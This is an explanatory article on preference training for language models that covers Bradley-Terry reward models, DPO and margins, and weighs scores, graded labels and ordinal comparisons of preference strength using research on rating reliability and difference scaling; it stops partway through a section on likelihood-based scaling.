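# Comparing the strength of preferences: collecting and using ordinal strength labels in preference training

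## Background: preference data, reward models and margins

Preference training is a late stage of building a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same request, have raters pick the better response in each pair, and then train the model to write more like the preferred responses. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters usually record only which response is better, not by how much.

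A label that records only which response a rater prefers leaves out how strong the preference is. Raters could give the strength as a score or with a word such as "slightly". More indirectly, they could compare two preferences and say which is stronger. Developers can turn the answers into numerical margins, which make the model separate the responses in some pairs further than in others.

### From labels to rewards

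Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that the rater preferred and a response $y^-$ that the rater rejected. The entry records the rater's opinion, whether the rater is a person or another language model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters work under instructions and often under time pressure, and two reasonable raters may disagree. Some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

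To learn from judgements that vary like this, developers need a rule that links the quality of two responses to the chance that a rater picks one of them. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives each response a number, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

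$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a chance of 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out what this formula assumes about raters. It assumes that every response has one true reward, and that each rater perceives that reward with a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. If the difference between a rater's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The logistic distribution is mainly a convenient assumption, and a Gaussian distribution would give a slightly different curve.

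A reward model is a network that computes such a number for any prompt and response. Usually it is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single value. Developers fit it by making the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the dataset, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

The quantity in the brackets is the reward difference. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every loss unchanged, so the data determine only these differences. RLHF then adds a reinforcement-learning stage, in which the language model, now called the policy, learns to write responses with high reward. A penalty keeps it close to a reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before preference training.

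### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the objective of the reinforcement-learning stage, which is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form:

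$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except that subtraction. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the optimal one, the loss becomes

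$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms, $\beta$ times the log ratio of policy to reference policy, is the implicit reward of a response. It is high when training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward difference of 1 means that the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Small changes per token (word piece) can produce this factor, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. If the preferred response has 200 tokens, an average rise of 0.05 in the log-probability of each is enough.

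### What a binary label omits

Preference strength is how much better the preferred response is, and researchers usually model it as the difference between the two responses' rewards. For example, if two preferences have true reward differences of 0.2 and 3, then under the Bradley-Terry model about 55% of raters would agree with the weaker preference and about 95% with the stronger. We could estimate these strengths from a hundred votes on each pair, but with only one vote per pair, both preferences get the same label in training.

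In reward modelling, each response typically takes part in a single comparison, which gets one vote. Sun and colleagues contrast this with chatbot arenas, where people vote between the outputs of different models. In the arena they cite, more than 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models.

A reward model can still learn something about preference strength from binary labels. Neural networks tend to give similar rewards to similar responses, so the model combines evidence from many similar pairs. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model partly recovered the true reward differences, well above the level of no learning. They also point out that this signal is indirect. If the model could treat a pair in isolation, a single label would put no limit on the reward difference, because widening it would always lower the loss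 further.

Even unlimited votes would not be enough to measure how strong a preference is. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale $q(x)$ that varies from prompt to prompt. The probability of a preference is then $\sigma(\Delta r / q(x))$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward difference, and votes can be used to estimate only the ratio $\Delta r / q(x)$. For example, if two responses are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly every rater picks the clean one, though none of them thinks it much better. A reward difference of 0.2 with a noise scale of 0.1 produces 88 per cent agreement, as does a difference of 2 with a noise scale of 1. Ordinary training uses the same noise scale for every prompt, so it equates agreement with strength. *MixDPO* (2026) makes the related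 criticism that using a single $\beta$ for all examples treats every preference as equally decisive.

### Why strength matters

Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose the risky action succeeds nine times in ten, the mediocre result has reward 0 and the catastrophe has reward −3. If the good result has reward 0.2, the risky action averages 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.12, so the safe action is better. If the good result has reward 3, the risky action averages 2.4 and is better. The three results have the same order in both cases, so even a complete set of binary labels would not distinguish the two cases.

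The size of reward differences matters even for a chatbot, which does not gamble in any obvious sense, if it is trained with the penalised objective from which DPO derives. Under that objective, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, a reward difference of 0.2 raises the odds of the better response by about a fifth, and a difference of 3 raises them twentyfold. Stretching some differences and shrinking others therefore changes the optimal policy, even if every pair keeps its order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the best response on top. That is correct for picking one response out of a batch, but not for the penalised objective.

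Strength also helps when comparisons are scarce. Suppose a rater strongly prefers response A to response C but only weakly prefers A to response B, all for the same prompt. Then B must be better than C, even though nobody compared them. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, a reward model that learned from rankings of preferences by strength matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent as much data. The strength signal was a simulated response time, so the saving with real raters could be smaller.

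### Margins

A margin is an amount that the developer subtracts from the reward difference inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-) - m(x,y^+,y^-)\big)$$

The same subtraction works in DPO, with implicit rewards in place of $r_\phi$.

Suppose a model gives a pair a reward difference of 1. Without a margin, the loss is $-\log \sigma(1) = 0.313$. Its gradient with respect to the reward difference is $-(1 - \sigma(1)) = -0.269$, which is negative because widening the difference lowers the loss. With a margin of 0.6, the input to the logistic function falls from 1 to 0.4, the loss rises to 0.513 and the gradient becomes −0.401. The margin therefore makes the gradient about 1.5 times as large in magnitude, and the reward difference would have to reach 1.6 for the loss to return to 0.313.

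The margin is a soft threshold, as Khorasani and colleagues stress for their own versions of the loss. When the reward difference equals the margin, the gradient is still −0.5. As the difference grows past the margin, the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so a model trained with a margin of 0.6 will not settle at a reward difference of 0.6.

Without a margin, the gradient of the loss shrinks as the reward difference grows, from a size of 0.450 at a difference of 0.2 to 0.047 at a difference of 3. The gradient is therefore largest for pairs that the model barely separates, including pairs that differ very little in quality and should stay close together. Margins that vary from pair to pair can correct for this, because a larger margin on a strong preference keeps the gradient large at reward differences where it would otherwise be small. A single margin for all pairs cannot do this,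 since it contains no information about which preferences are strong.

To vary the margin, some developers assign a fixed value to each category of a graded label such as "much better". Others use the difference between two ratings, or the output of another reward model.

### Comparing two preferences

The alternative is to get the information from strength comparisons. A rater sees two preferences, A over B and C over D, and judges which is the stronger. If the answer is A over B, then

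$$r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D)$$

The two preferences may belong to different prompts. For example, A might be a correct drug dosage and B a dangerous one, while C and D are two birthday poems, of which C scans slightly better. Most people could say immediately which choice matters more, but would struggle to put a number on either. Each side of the formula is a difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt, so the formula never compares a dosage directly with a poem, and any arbitrary amount added to all rewards for a prompt cancels out here too.

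In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) proposed using this kind of label, which they call a "preference over preferences" (PoP), to derive margins for language-model training. The idea is much older, and in 1955 Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet built a theory of utility on comparisons of differences. Chittepu and colleagues name as their forerunner MACBETH (Bana e Costa and Vansnick, 1994), a decision-analysis method that builds a numerical scale of value from qualitative judgements of how much more attractive one option is than another.

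Ordinal strength labels add a way to use the rater's answer directly in the loss. The reward difference that the model currently computes for the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. For example, if the rater judges A over B to be the stronger preference and the model's current reward difference for C over D is 0.6, then the margin for A over B is 0.6.

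## Deciding whether to ask for scores, graded labels or comparisons of strength

A developer can learn something about how strong a preference is from scores, graded labels or strength comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues favour strength comparisons because they require less precision from the rater, who only decides which of two preferences is stronger and doesn't place either on a scale. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but most of the evidence for it comes from related tasks, and strength comparisons are expensive to collect.

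### What each label demands of the rater

Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, have true values of 9, 7, 5 and 2. A beats B by 2 and C beats D by 3, so the preference for C over D is stronger. Now suppose a rater reports the square of each value, giving scores of 81, 49, 25 and 4. These scores still identify the better response in each pair. But the gap between A and B is now 32 and the gap between C and D is 21, so the preference for A over B wrongly appears stronger.

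A rater who spreads out the good responses and lumps the poor ones together distorts the gaps between scores much as squaring the scores would. Score gaps are guaranteed to keep the same order as the gaps in value only if scores rise in a straight line with value, so that equal gaps in value always produce equal gaps in score. Raters whose scores go into the same dataset also need the same slope. If one rater's point represents half as much value as another's, the developer cannot compare their score gaps.

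Graded strength labels demand less of raters than scores do. The rater judges the gap between two responses directly and needs only a cut-off between "slightly" and "much" that stays the same over time and across raters. Uneven spacing between the grades matters only if the developer assigns them numbers such as 1, 2 and 3. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) avoids assigning numbers by using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The drawback of grades is that they don't record differences in strength between preferences in the same category.

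A strength comparison has no cut-offs, so the answer depends only on the order of the perceived strengths. A rater who perceives a gap of 2 for A over B and 3 for C over D will answer that C over D is stronger, and would give the same answer if some private scale of strength turned the gaps into 4 and 9. A generous rater and a strict one can therefore agree, and a rater's standards can drift between questions without affecting the answers.

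This protection covers only the step from the perceived strengths to the answer. If the squaring happens earlier, so that the responses themselves strike the rater as worth 81, 49, 25 and 4, the rater feels a larger gap between A and B than between C and D, and sincerely gives the wrong answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares relative judgements with rubric scoring, contains a possible example. Human annotators picked the higher-quality outputs more often than chance, but under one assumption about the effect of length, about 66 per cent of that advantage was associated with length. Longer outputs may really have been better, but raters who reward length for its own sake will also do so when they compare two preferences.

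Random error can also make a strength comparison much harder to get right than either of the preferences in it. Suppose that a rater perceives each value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The rater will correctly prefer A to B about 92 per cent of the time. But the two gaps differ by only 1, and the errors on all four responses affect the comparison between them, so the rater picks the stronger preference only about 69 per cent of the time. Subtracting ratings would involve the same four errors, so this is not a reason to prefer ratings.

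Some raters may have no real preference to compare. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers can reflect stable preferences, weak preferences that depend on context, or no underlying preference. A rater who is forced to say which of two preferences is stronger will still produce a label, even if they hold neither.

### How consistently people use scales

Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, asked eight crowdworkers to judge answers, mostly written by language models, to questions about articles. The workers chose between "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" and "missing all" according to how much relevant information an answer left out, and explained each choice. Five workers judged each answer, and they agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation between two workers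 of 0.325, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. In one case, some workers named the same omission but disagreed on whether it was minor or major.

Wadhwa and colleagues then had GPT-4 convert each label and explanation into a score out of 100, following a written rubric. "Missing minor" averaged 78.6 and "missing major" 50.9, with "complete" fixed at 100 and "missing all" at 0. The drop from "complete" to "missing major" spans two categories and the drop from "missing major" to "missing all" spans only one, yet they are nearly equal in points (49.1 and 50.9). Much of this spacing came from the rubric, which set deductions of 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for major ones. Even so, a developer who treats the categories as equally spaced is making an assumption that can fail under a reasonable rubric.

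However, rescaling did not make the workers agree more. Their average correlation was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. If they had differed mainly in how they used the labels, a common scale should have increased agreement, so much of the disagreement was probably about the answers themselves. Strength comparisons would not remove that disagreement. The workers judged one answer at a time, so it is unknown whether they would have agreed more about comparisons.

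Rating scales also lose distinctions because they have few steps. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both five-point ratings of responses and graded preferences between them. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases. Subtracting one rating from the other would give these preferences a strength of zero. However, raw agreement between raters on the graded preferences was only moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 1 is perfect).

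### Best-worst scaling

The best evidence that relative judgements are more reliable than ratings comes from best-worst scaling. A rater sees a small set of items, usually four or five, and picks the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. Each item appears in several sets. Its score is the share of times raters picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. With four items, the two picks give the order of five of the six possible pairs. The best item ranks above the other three and the worst ranks below the remaining two, so only the order of the middle two is unknown.

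*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, with the same total number of annotations for each method. The researchers split the annotations at random into halves, computed scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30 per cent as many annotations. The difference was far larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

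They also had workers rate 180 of the terms a second time, a few minutes to a few days later. In 37 per cent of cases the worker gave a different number, differing by 1.27 points on average, and the inconsistency grew with the delay.

Studies of faces give a similar result. In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019) had 332 people judge how distinctive 30 faces were. Half of the people used a nine-point scale and half used best-worst scaling, and they repeated the task five to six days later on average. The correlation between a person's first and second scores averaged 0.66 for best-worst scaling and 0.53 for ratings. When another 202 people judged trustworthiness, the figures were 0.76 and 0.63. In *Beyond Likert ratings*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2021) also found that best-worst scaling worked better with 73 children aged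 five and six.

Burton and colleagues attribute the difference to how people use rating scales. Raters avoid the ends of the scale, and some save the top score for an imagined face better than any in the set. They also have to remember their earlier answers to stay consistent, whereas in a best-worst choice they only have to compare the faces on the screen.

Neither team ensured that the two methods took raters equal effort. In the face experiments, people who used best-worst scaling saw each face in five or six sets, while the others rated each face once, and some of the extra consistency may come from the repetition. Kiritchenko and Mohammad matched the number of annotations but did not measure the mental effort involved. The advantage of best-worst scaling also shrinks as the number of raters grows. In the distinctiveness experiment, the reliability of the group's scores with eight raters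 was 0.703 for best-worst scaling and 0.655 for ratings. With 166 raters, it was 0.984 and 0.978. Preference datasets usually have very few raters per item, and relative judgement helps most under that condition.

All of this supports strength comparisons only by analogy. Best-worst scaling compares items, and its closest relative in preference training is the ordinary binary label, which records which of two responses is better. Chittepu and colleagues extend the reasoning from items to the gaps between items. The extension is plausible, because raters would drift and use a scale of strengths unevenly, just as they do with a scale of quality. But they have to keep four long texts in mind instead of four words or faces, and judge two gaps at once. Chittepu and colleagues took their labels from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models score responses, or from the model GPT-4.1-mini.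 They used no human raters, so their results don't show how reliably people can compare the strength of preferences.

### Asking the same rater twice

A small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to the real task. Participants saw two chatbot responses to one of their own queries, only one of which drew on stored information about them. They marked one response as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs they had first marked "much better" (73.9 per cent) and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6 per cent).

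This is what we would expect if grades contain real information about strength, but the evidence is weak. The difference of 15 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −7 to 37, even before allowing for the answers coming from only ten people. Moving to "about the same" also counted as not choosing the same side, so fewer than 41 per cent of the slight preferences may have reversed.

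If slight preferences are this unstable, the weaker preference in many strength comparisons will point the wrong way, but the comparison can still be correct. Suppose a rater judges the preference for A over B to be stronger than the preference for C over D, but D is in fact better than C. Then $r(C) - r(D)$ is negative, so the inequality $r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D)$ still holds as long as A is better than B. Getting the direction of the stronger preference wrong would do more harm, but raters are less likely to make that mistake.

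### Cost and information per label

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a binary preference label carries at most one bit. A four-level label, with "much better" and "slightly better" for each response, carries at most two bits, one for direction and one for strength, and the rater still reads only two responses. Asking which of two preferences is stronger, when their directions are already known, yields at most one bit and requires the rater to read four responses.

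| Label | Responses read | Most information | What puts strengths in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary preference | 2 | 1 bit | Nothing: it records no strength |
| Two five-point ratings | 2 | 4.6 bits | Scores that rise in a straight line with value, at the same slope for all raters |
| Four-level label | 2 | 2 bits | Cut-offs that stay fixed and that all raters share |
| Strength comparison | 4 | 1 bit | Correct perception of which gap is larger |

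Comparing the strength of preferences can require a lot of reading. In their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues trained on 120,000 strength comparisons built from about 60,000 preferences. If people had done all the labelling, they would have read about 120,000 responses to label the preferences and another 480,000, counting repeats, to compare their strength. A rater who compares two preferences straight after labelling both could skip most of the second reading.

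Graded labels also order many pairs of preferences at once. If 1,000 preferences fall evenly into three grades of strength, the 1,000 labels order about two-thirds of the 499,500 possible pairs. A strength comparison directly orders one pair, though combining it with other answers can order more. Ranking all 1,000 preferences would take at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, even with perfect raters, because each answer can at best halve the number of rankings that remain possible. But comparisons can separate preferences within the same grade, which three-grade labels from a perfectly consistent rater can't do, however many are collected.

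Evidence on whether comparisons take less time than ratings is mixed. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants took 10.7 seconds per item to compare paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate them, a saving of about 60 per cent. But it takes more comparisons than ratings to learn the same amount. For 1,000 paintings, the paper estimates that rating would take 38 hours and that enough comparisons for similar performance would take 30, which reduces the saving to 21 per cent. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports no significant time advantage for comparisons among eight participants, although the comparisons were more consistent between raters. Reading the captions took up much of the roughly ten seconds needed for a rating. Chatbot responses are longer, so comparing two could easily take nearly twice as long as rating one.

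### The case for asking for numbers

The argument for strength comparisons assumes that knowing the order of preference strengths is enough. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need cardinal feedback, meaning labels that measure how much better one response is than another in units that can be added up.

Whitfill and Slocum's main theorem concerns datasets that record only which of two responses to a prompt is better. The proof compares two models that differ on just two prompts. The first model gives the better response to prompt 1, and the second gives the better response to prompt 2. Two developers may agree on which responses are better but want different models because one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2. Their binary labels would be identical, so a training algorithm that uses only those labels must return the same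 model to both, and one of them won't get the model they want. Trade-offs between prompts also occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27 per cent of the prompts while the overall loss fell.

The theorem does not cover labels that rank preferences by strength. In the proof's example, the first model is the right choice exactly when its advantage on prompt 1 is larger than the second model's advantage on prompt 2, so one comparison of strength is enough to choose between them.

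With three prompts, comparisons of strength can again fail to show which model is better overall. Suppose the first model is better on prompt 1 by 4, and the second is better on prompts 2 and 3 by 2 and 1. The first model wins overall, 4 to 3. If its advantage on prompt 1 were only 2.5, it would lose, but every strength comparison among the three preferences would come out the same. A rater could settle the matter with an intermediate response to prompt 1 that splits the gap there into two parts. If one part is larger than the gap on prompt 2 and the other is larger than the gap on prompt 3, the first model wins overall. But someone has to find such a response and pay for the extra comparisons.

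*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) examines whether comparisons provide enough information about how strong preferences are to choose a response with high welfare. Strength comparisons help less when welfare depends on several people, because each answer comes from a single rater and does not show whether that rater cares more than someone else.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers did this for the more than 25,000 pairs of responses in the public dataset CardinalPrefs. The payments were hypothetical. Labellers gave a high value, 6.34, to getting a full answer about data structures instead of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and a low value, 0.13, to getting one accurate explanation of the term "nuclear family" instead of another. The labellers informally reported that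 stating an amount made each label take 6 to 10 per cent longer, which is far less time than reading a second pair of responses would add.

To check whether the amounts were more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on them and another with ordinary DPO, then measured how well each model's implicit reward differences predicted the amounts on held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 55.92 per cent lower for the model trained on amounts. The amounts evidently contain some signal, but the test favours the model trained on them. Ordinary DPO gets no information about the units, so part of its error may come from a difference in scale. The test also did not include graded labels or strength comparisons.

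In a better test, labellers chose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts favoured the model that the labeller preferred in 90.27 per cent of 401 cases, against 83.29 per cent for binary labels. In full-scale training, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often on held-out data (51.6 per cent for amounts and 51.1 per cent for binary labels). Weighting each pair by its stated amount raised these figures to 56.7 and 52.8 per cent, so the gain came on the pairs that labellers cared about most.

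Stated amounts have a precision problem too. Whitfill and Slocum assume that $5 is worth five times as much to a labeller as $1, and they divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This does not correct for a labeller who exaggerates large amounts. But an amount is safer than a pair of ratings because it describes a whole preference. A labeller who feels gaps of 2 and 3 but reports their squares will state 4 and 9, which are the wrong sizes but in the right order. Two amounts from one labeller therefore imply the answer to a strength comparison, provided the labeller's habits stay the same from one question to the next.

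### Choosing a label

A developer could therefore collect an amount or grade for each preference and use only the order of the labels given by the same rater. Kaufmann and colleagues take this precaution with response times, comparing them only within one annotator's work because people differ in their usual speed. The developer loses information about the size of the differences between labels, which is the least trustworthy part, but doesn't need to show raters a second pair of responses for each judgment. Explicit strength comparisons would then be worth adding where a rater's standards drift or too many preferences share a grade.

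A pilot in which raters answer the same questions twice, a few days apart, can show whether the extra reading is worthwhile. If a rater answers a two-way question correctly with probability $p$, and the errors on the two occasions are independent, the answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 58 per cent corresponds to an accuracy of 70 per cent, and 74.5 per cent to an accuracy of 85 per cent. If both answers are equally likely, a label carries 0.12 bits at 70 per cent accuracy and 0.39 bits at 85 per cent.

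Suppose that raters are 70 per cent accurate when they mark a preference as slight or strong, which takes five extra seconds, and 85 per cent accurate when they compare the strength of two preferences, which takes a minute. The grades then yield more than three times as much information per hour of work. Comparisons would yield more only if each took less than about 16 seconds, which is conceivable for short responses that the rater has just read. Checking how often raters agree with their own earlier answers can overstate accuracy, though, because a rater who consistently favours long answers will make the same mistake both times.

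## Knowing what comparisons of strength can reveal

Raters who compare the strength of two preferences say only which is stronger. If there are enough different responses to compare, their answers can still show the relative size of the margins, for example that one preference is twice as strong as another. This is difficult because preference datasets usually contain many prompts and only a few responses to each.

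### How an order of differences can fix a scale

If a developer can produce responses of any quality to one prompt, and a rater can compare the strength of any two preferences between them without error, the developer can place any response on a numerical scale without asking the rater for a number. The developer gives the worst response, D, the value 0 and the best, A, the value 1, then finds a response M for which the preference for A over M is exactly as strong as the preference for M over D. M must have the value 0.5. To place another response, X, that is better than M, the developer finds the midpoint between M and A, which has the value 0.75, and asks the rater whether X is better or worse than that midpoint. Ten halvings locate X to within about a thousandth of the range.

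A scale that preserves only the order of the responses may not keep equal gaps equal. Suppose a rater judges the gap between A and M to be equal to the gap between M and D, so A is at 1, M at 0.5 and D at 0. Squaring these values preserves the order but moves M to 0.25, which makes the first gap 0.75 and the second 0.25.

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume a set of alternatives and a person who judges which of two alternatives is better and which of two differences between alternatives is larger. Eleven axioms describe these judgements.

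Eight of the axioms concern consistency. The person can compare any two alternatives and any two differences, and both kinds of judgement are transitive. A difference has the same size in either direction, and replacing an alternative with an equally good one doesn't change any difference. If B lies between A and C, the difference between A and B is smaller than the difference between A and C. Adjacent differences also add up. If B lies between A and C, and F between E and G, and if the A–B difference is no larger than the E–F difference and the B–C difference is no larger than the F–G difference, then the A–C difference is no larger than the E–G difference.

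The remaining three axioms require the set of alternatives to be rich:

- Any two alternatives have a midpoint.
- If one difference is smaller than another, some alternative inside the larger one marks off a part at least as big as the smaller one.
- However small a difference is, a finite number of equal steps no bigger than it will cover any other difference.

When all eleven axioms hold, there is a function $\varphi$ that gives each alternative a number, with better alternatives getting higher numbers, such that

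$$|\varphi(x) - \varphi(y)| \le |\varphi(z) - \varphi(w)|$$

exactly when the person judges the difference between $x$ and $y$ to be no greater than the difference between $z$ and $w$. Any other function that does this equals $a\varphi + b$ for some positive $a$ and some $b$. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way: they have different zeros and different units, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. So the answers determine how many times stronger one preference is than another.

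The theorem challenged ordinalism, the doctrine in economics that only the order of a person's preferences has meaning. According to Baccelli and Mongin (2016), Suppes broke with ordinalism by treating utility as a measure of preference differences, but still tied utility to choices. For example, in one experiment that Suppes and Winet proposed, a housewife receives a toaster and a waxer, and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice of trade reveals which gain she considers larger. She is also simply choosing between two bundles, the waffle iron and the waxer or the toaster and the blender. The method works only if the value of each appliance doesn't depend on which other appliance she has.

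Suppes and Winet also accepted direct introspection for some purposes, such as welfare economics. A rater who says which of two preferences is stronger gives this kind of introspective answer.

### What a finite set of answers leaves open

No finite set of responses that differ in quality can satisfy the richness axioms, because every midpoint creates two new gaps that also need midpoints. Suppes and Winet concede that their six household appliances do not satisfy them, but expect a longer list to come closer.

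Even with only four responses, comparing the strength of preferences leaves much about the gaps in quality undetermined. Let A, B, C and D be in descending order of quality, with a difference of 1 between A and D, and call the three gaps between neighbours $a$ (A over B), $b$ (B over C) and $c$ (C over D). A rater judges that $a > b > c$. Since $a$ is the largest of three positive numbers that sum to 1, it must lie between 1/3 and 1. The developer then asks whether the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for B over D. The gap between B and D is $b + c$, which equals $1 - a$, so $a$ is more than 1/2 if the rater says yes and between 1/3 and 1/2 if the rater says no.

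After the "yes", no further strength comparison among these four responses can narrow the range. Gaps of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 give the same answer to every comparison as gaps of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Yet the preference for A over B is about twice as strong as the preference for B over C in the first case and about thirteen times as strong in the second. A developer who wants margins proportional to strength can't tell from these comparisons which ratio is right.

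A fifth response, E, can narrow the range of $a$. If the rater places E halfway between A and B, and judges the preference for B over D to be stronger than the preference for E over B, then $a/2 < 1 - a$. This means $a$ is less than 2/3, so it now lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, give a guarantee for larger sets. They assume that the answers are free of error and include every comparison between two differences that share an item, such as A–B against A–C. If no point on a scale from 0 to 1 is further than $\alpha$ from one of the items, and there are items at both ends, the answers determine every position to within

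$$2\alpha\left(\log_2\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{3}{2}\right)$$

once the zero and the unit have been chosen. With 51 evenly spaced responses, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the formula guarantees an error below about 0.16. With 501 responses, the bound is about 0.02. These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller. But they show that order alone fixes a scale only slowly, even when raters make no mistakes.

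### Building scales from real answers

Researchers in three fields have built numerical scales from judgements about differences. Of their methods, MACBETH is the closest to a practical decision tool, and Chittepu and colleagues name it as their forerunner. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of MACBETH*, Bana e Costa, De Corte and Vansnick write that they intend it for groups as well as individuals. The person using it describes each difference in attractiveness between options with a label, from "very weak" to "extreme". The labels don't compare two differences directly, but they show which is larger whenever the two fall into separate categories.

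The method then checks whether any numerical scale could fit the answers. If a person calls the difference between A and B "moderate" but the differences between B and C and between A and C "weak", no scale will fit, because the difference between A and C includes the difference between A and B and so must be larger. The person has to revise one of the judgements. If the answers are consistent, linear programming finds a scale that fits them. Many other scales would usually fit too, so the person reviews the proposed numbers before using them.

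Interactive revision suits a committee with a dozen options, but not a dataset with thousands of contradictory labels. Maximum likelihood difference scaling (MLDS), which Laurence Maloney and Joong Nam Yang introduced in vision science in 2003, allows for contradictions by treating them as noise. Observers see two pairs of stimuli, for example four grey discs, and say which pair shows the greater difference. According to Maloney and Knoblauch (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling Visual Appearance*, the model assumes that an observer perceives both differences, subtracts one from the other and adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the perceived values are $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_N$, the probability that the observer calls the pair $(i,j)$ more different than the pair $(k,l)$ is

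$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\psi_i - \psi_j| - |\psi_k - \psi_l|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the logistic function in place of $\Phi$, this would be the Bradley-Terry model applied to preferences instead of responses.

Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, write out the likelihood of a whole set of independent answers. Let $R_q$ be 1 if the observer chose the first pair in question $q$ and 0 otherwise. Then

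$$\mathcal{L} = \prod_{q} p_q^{R_q}\,(1 - p_q)^{1 - R_q}$$

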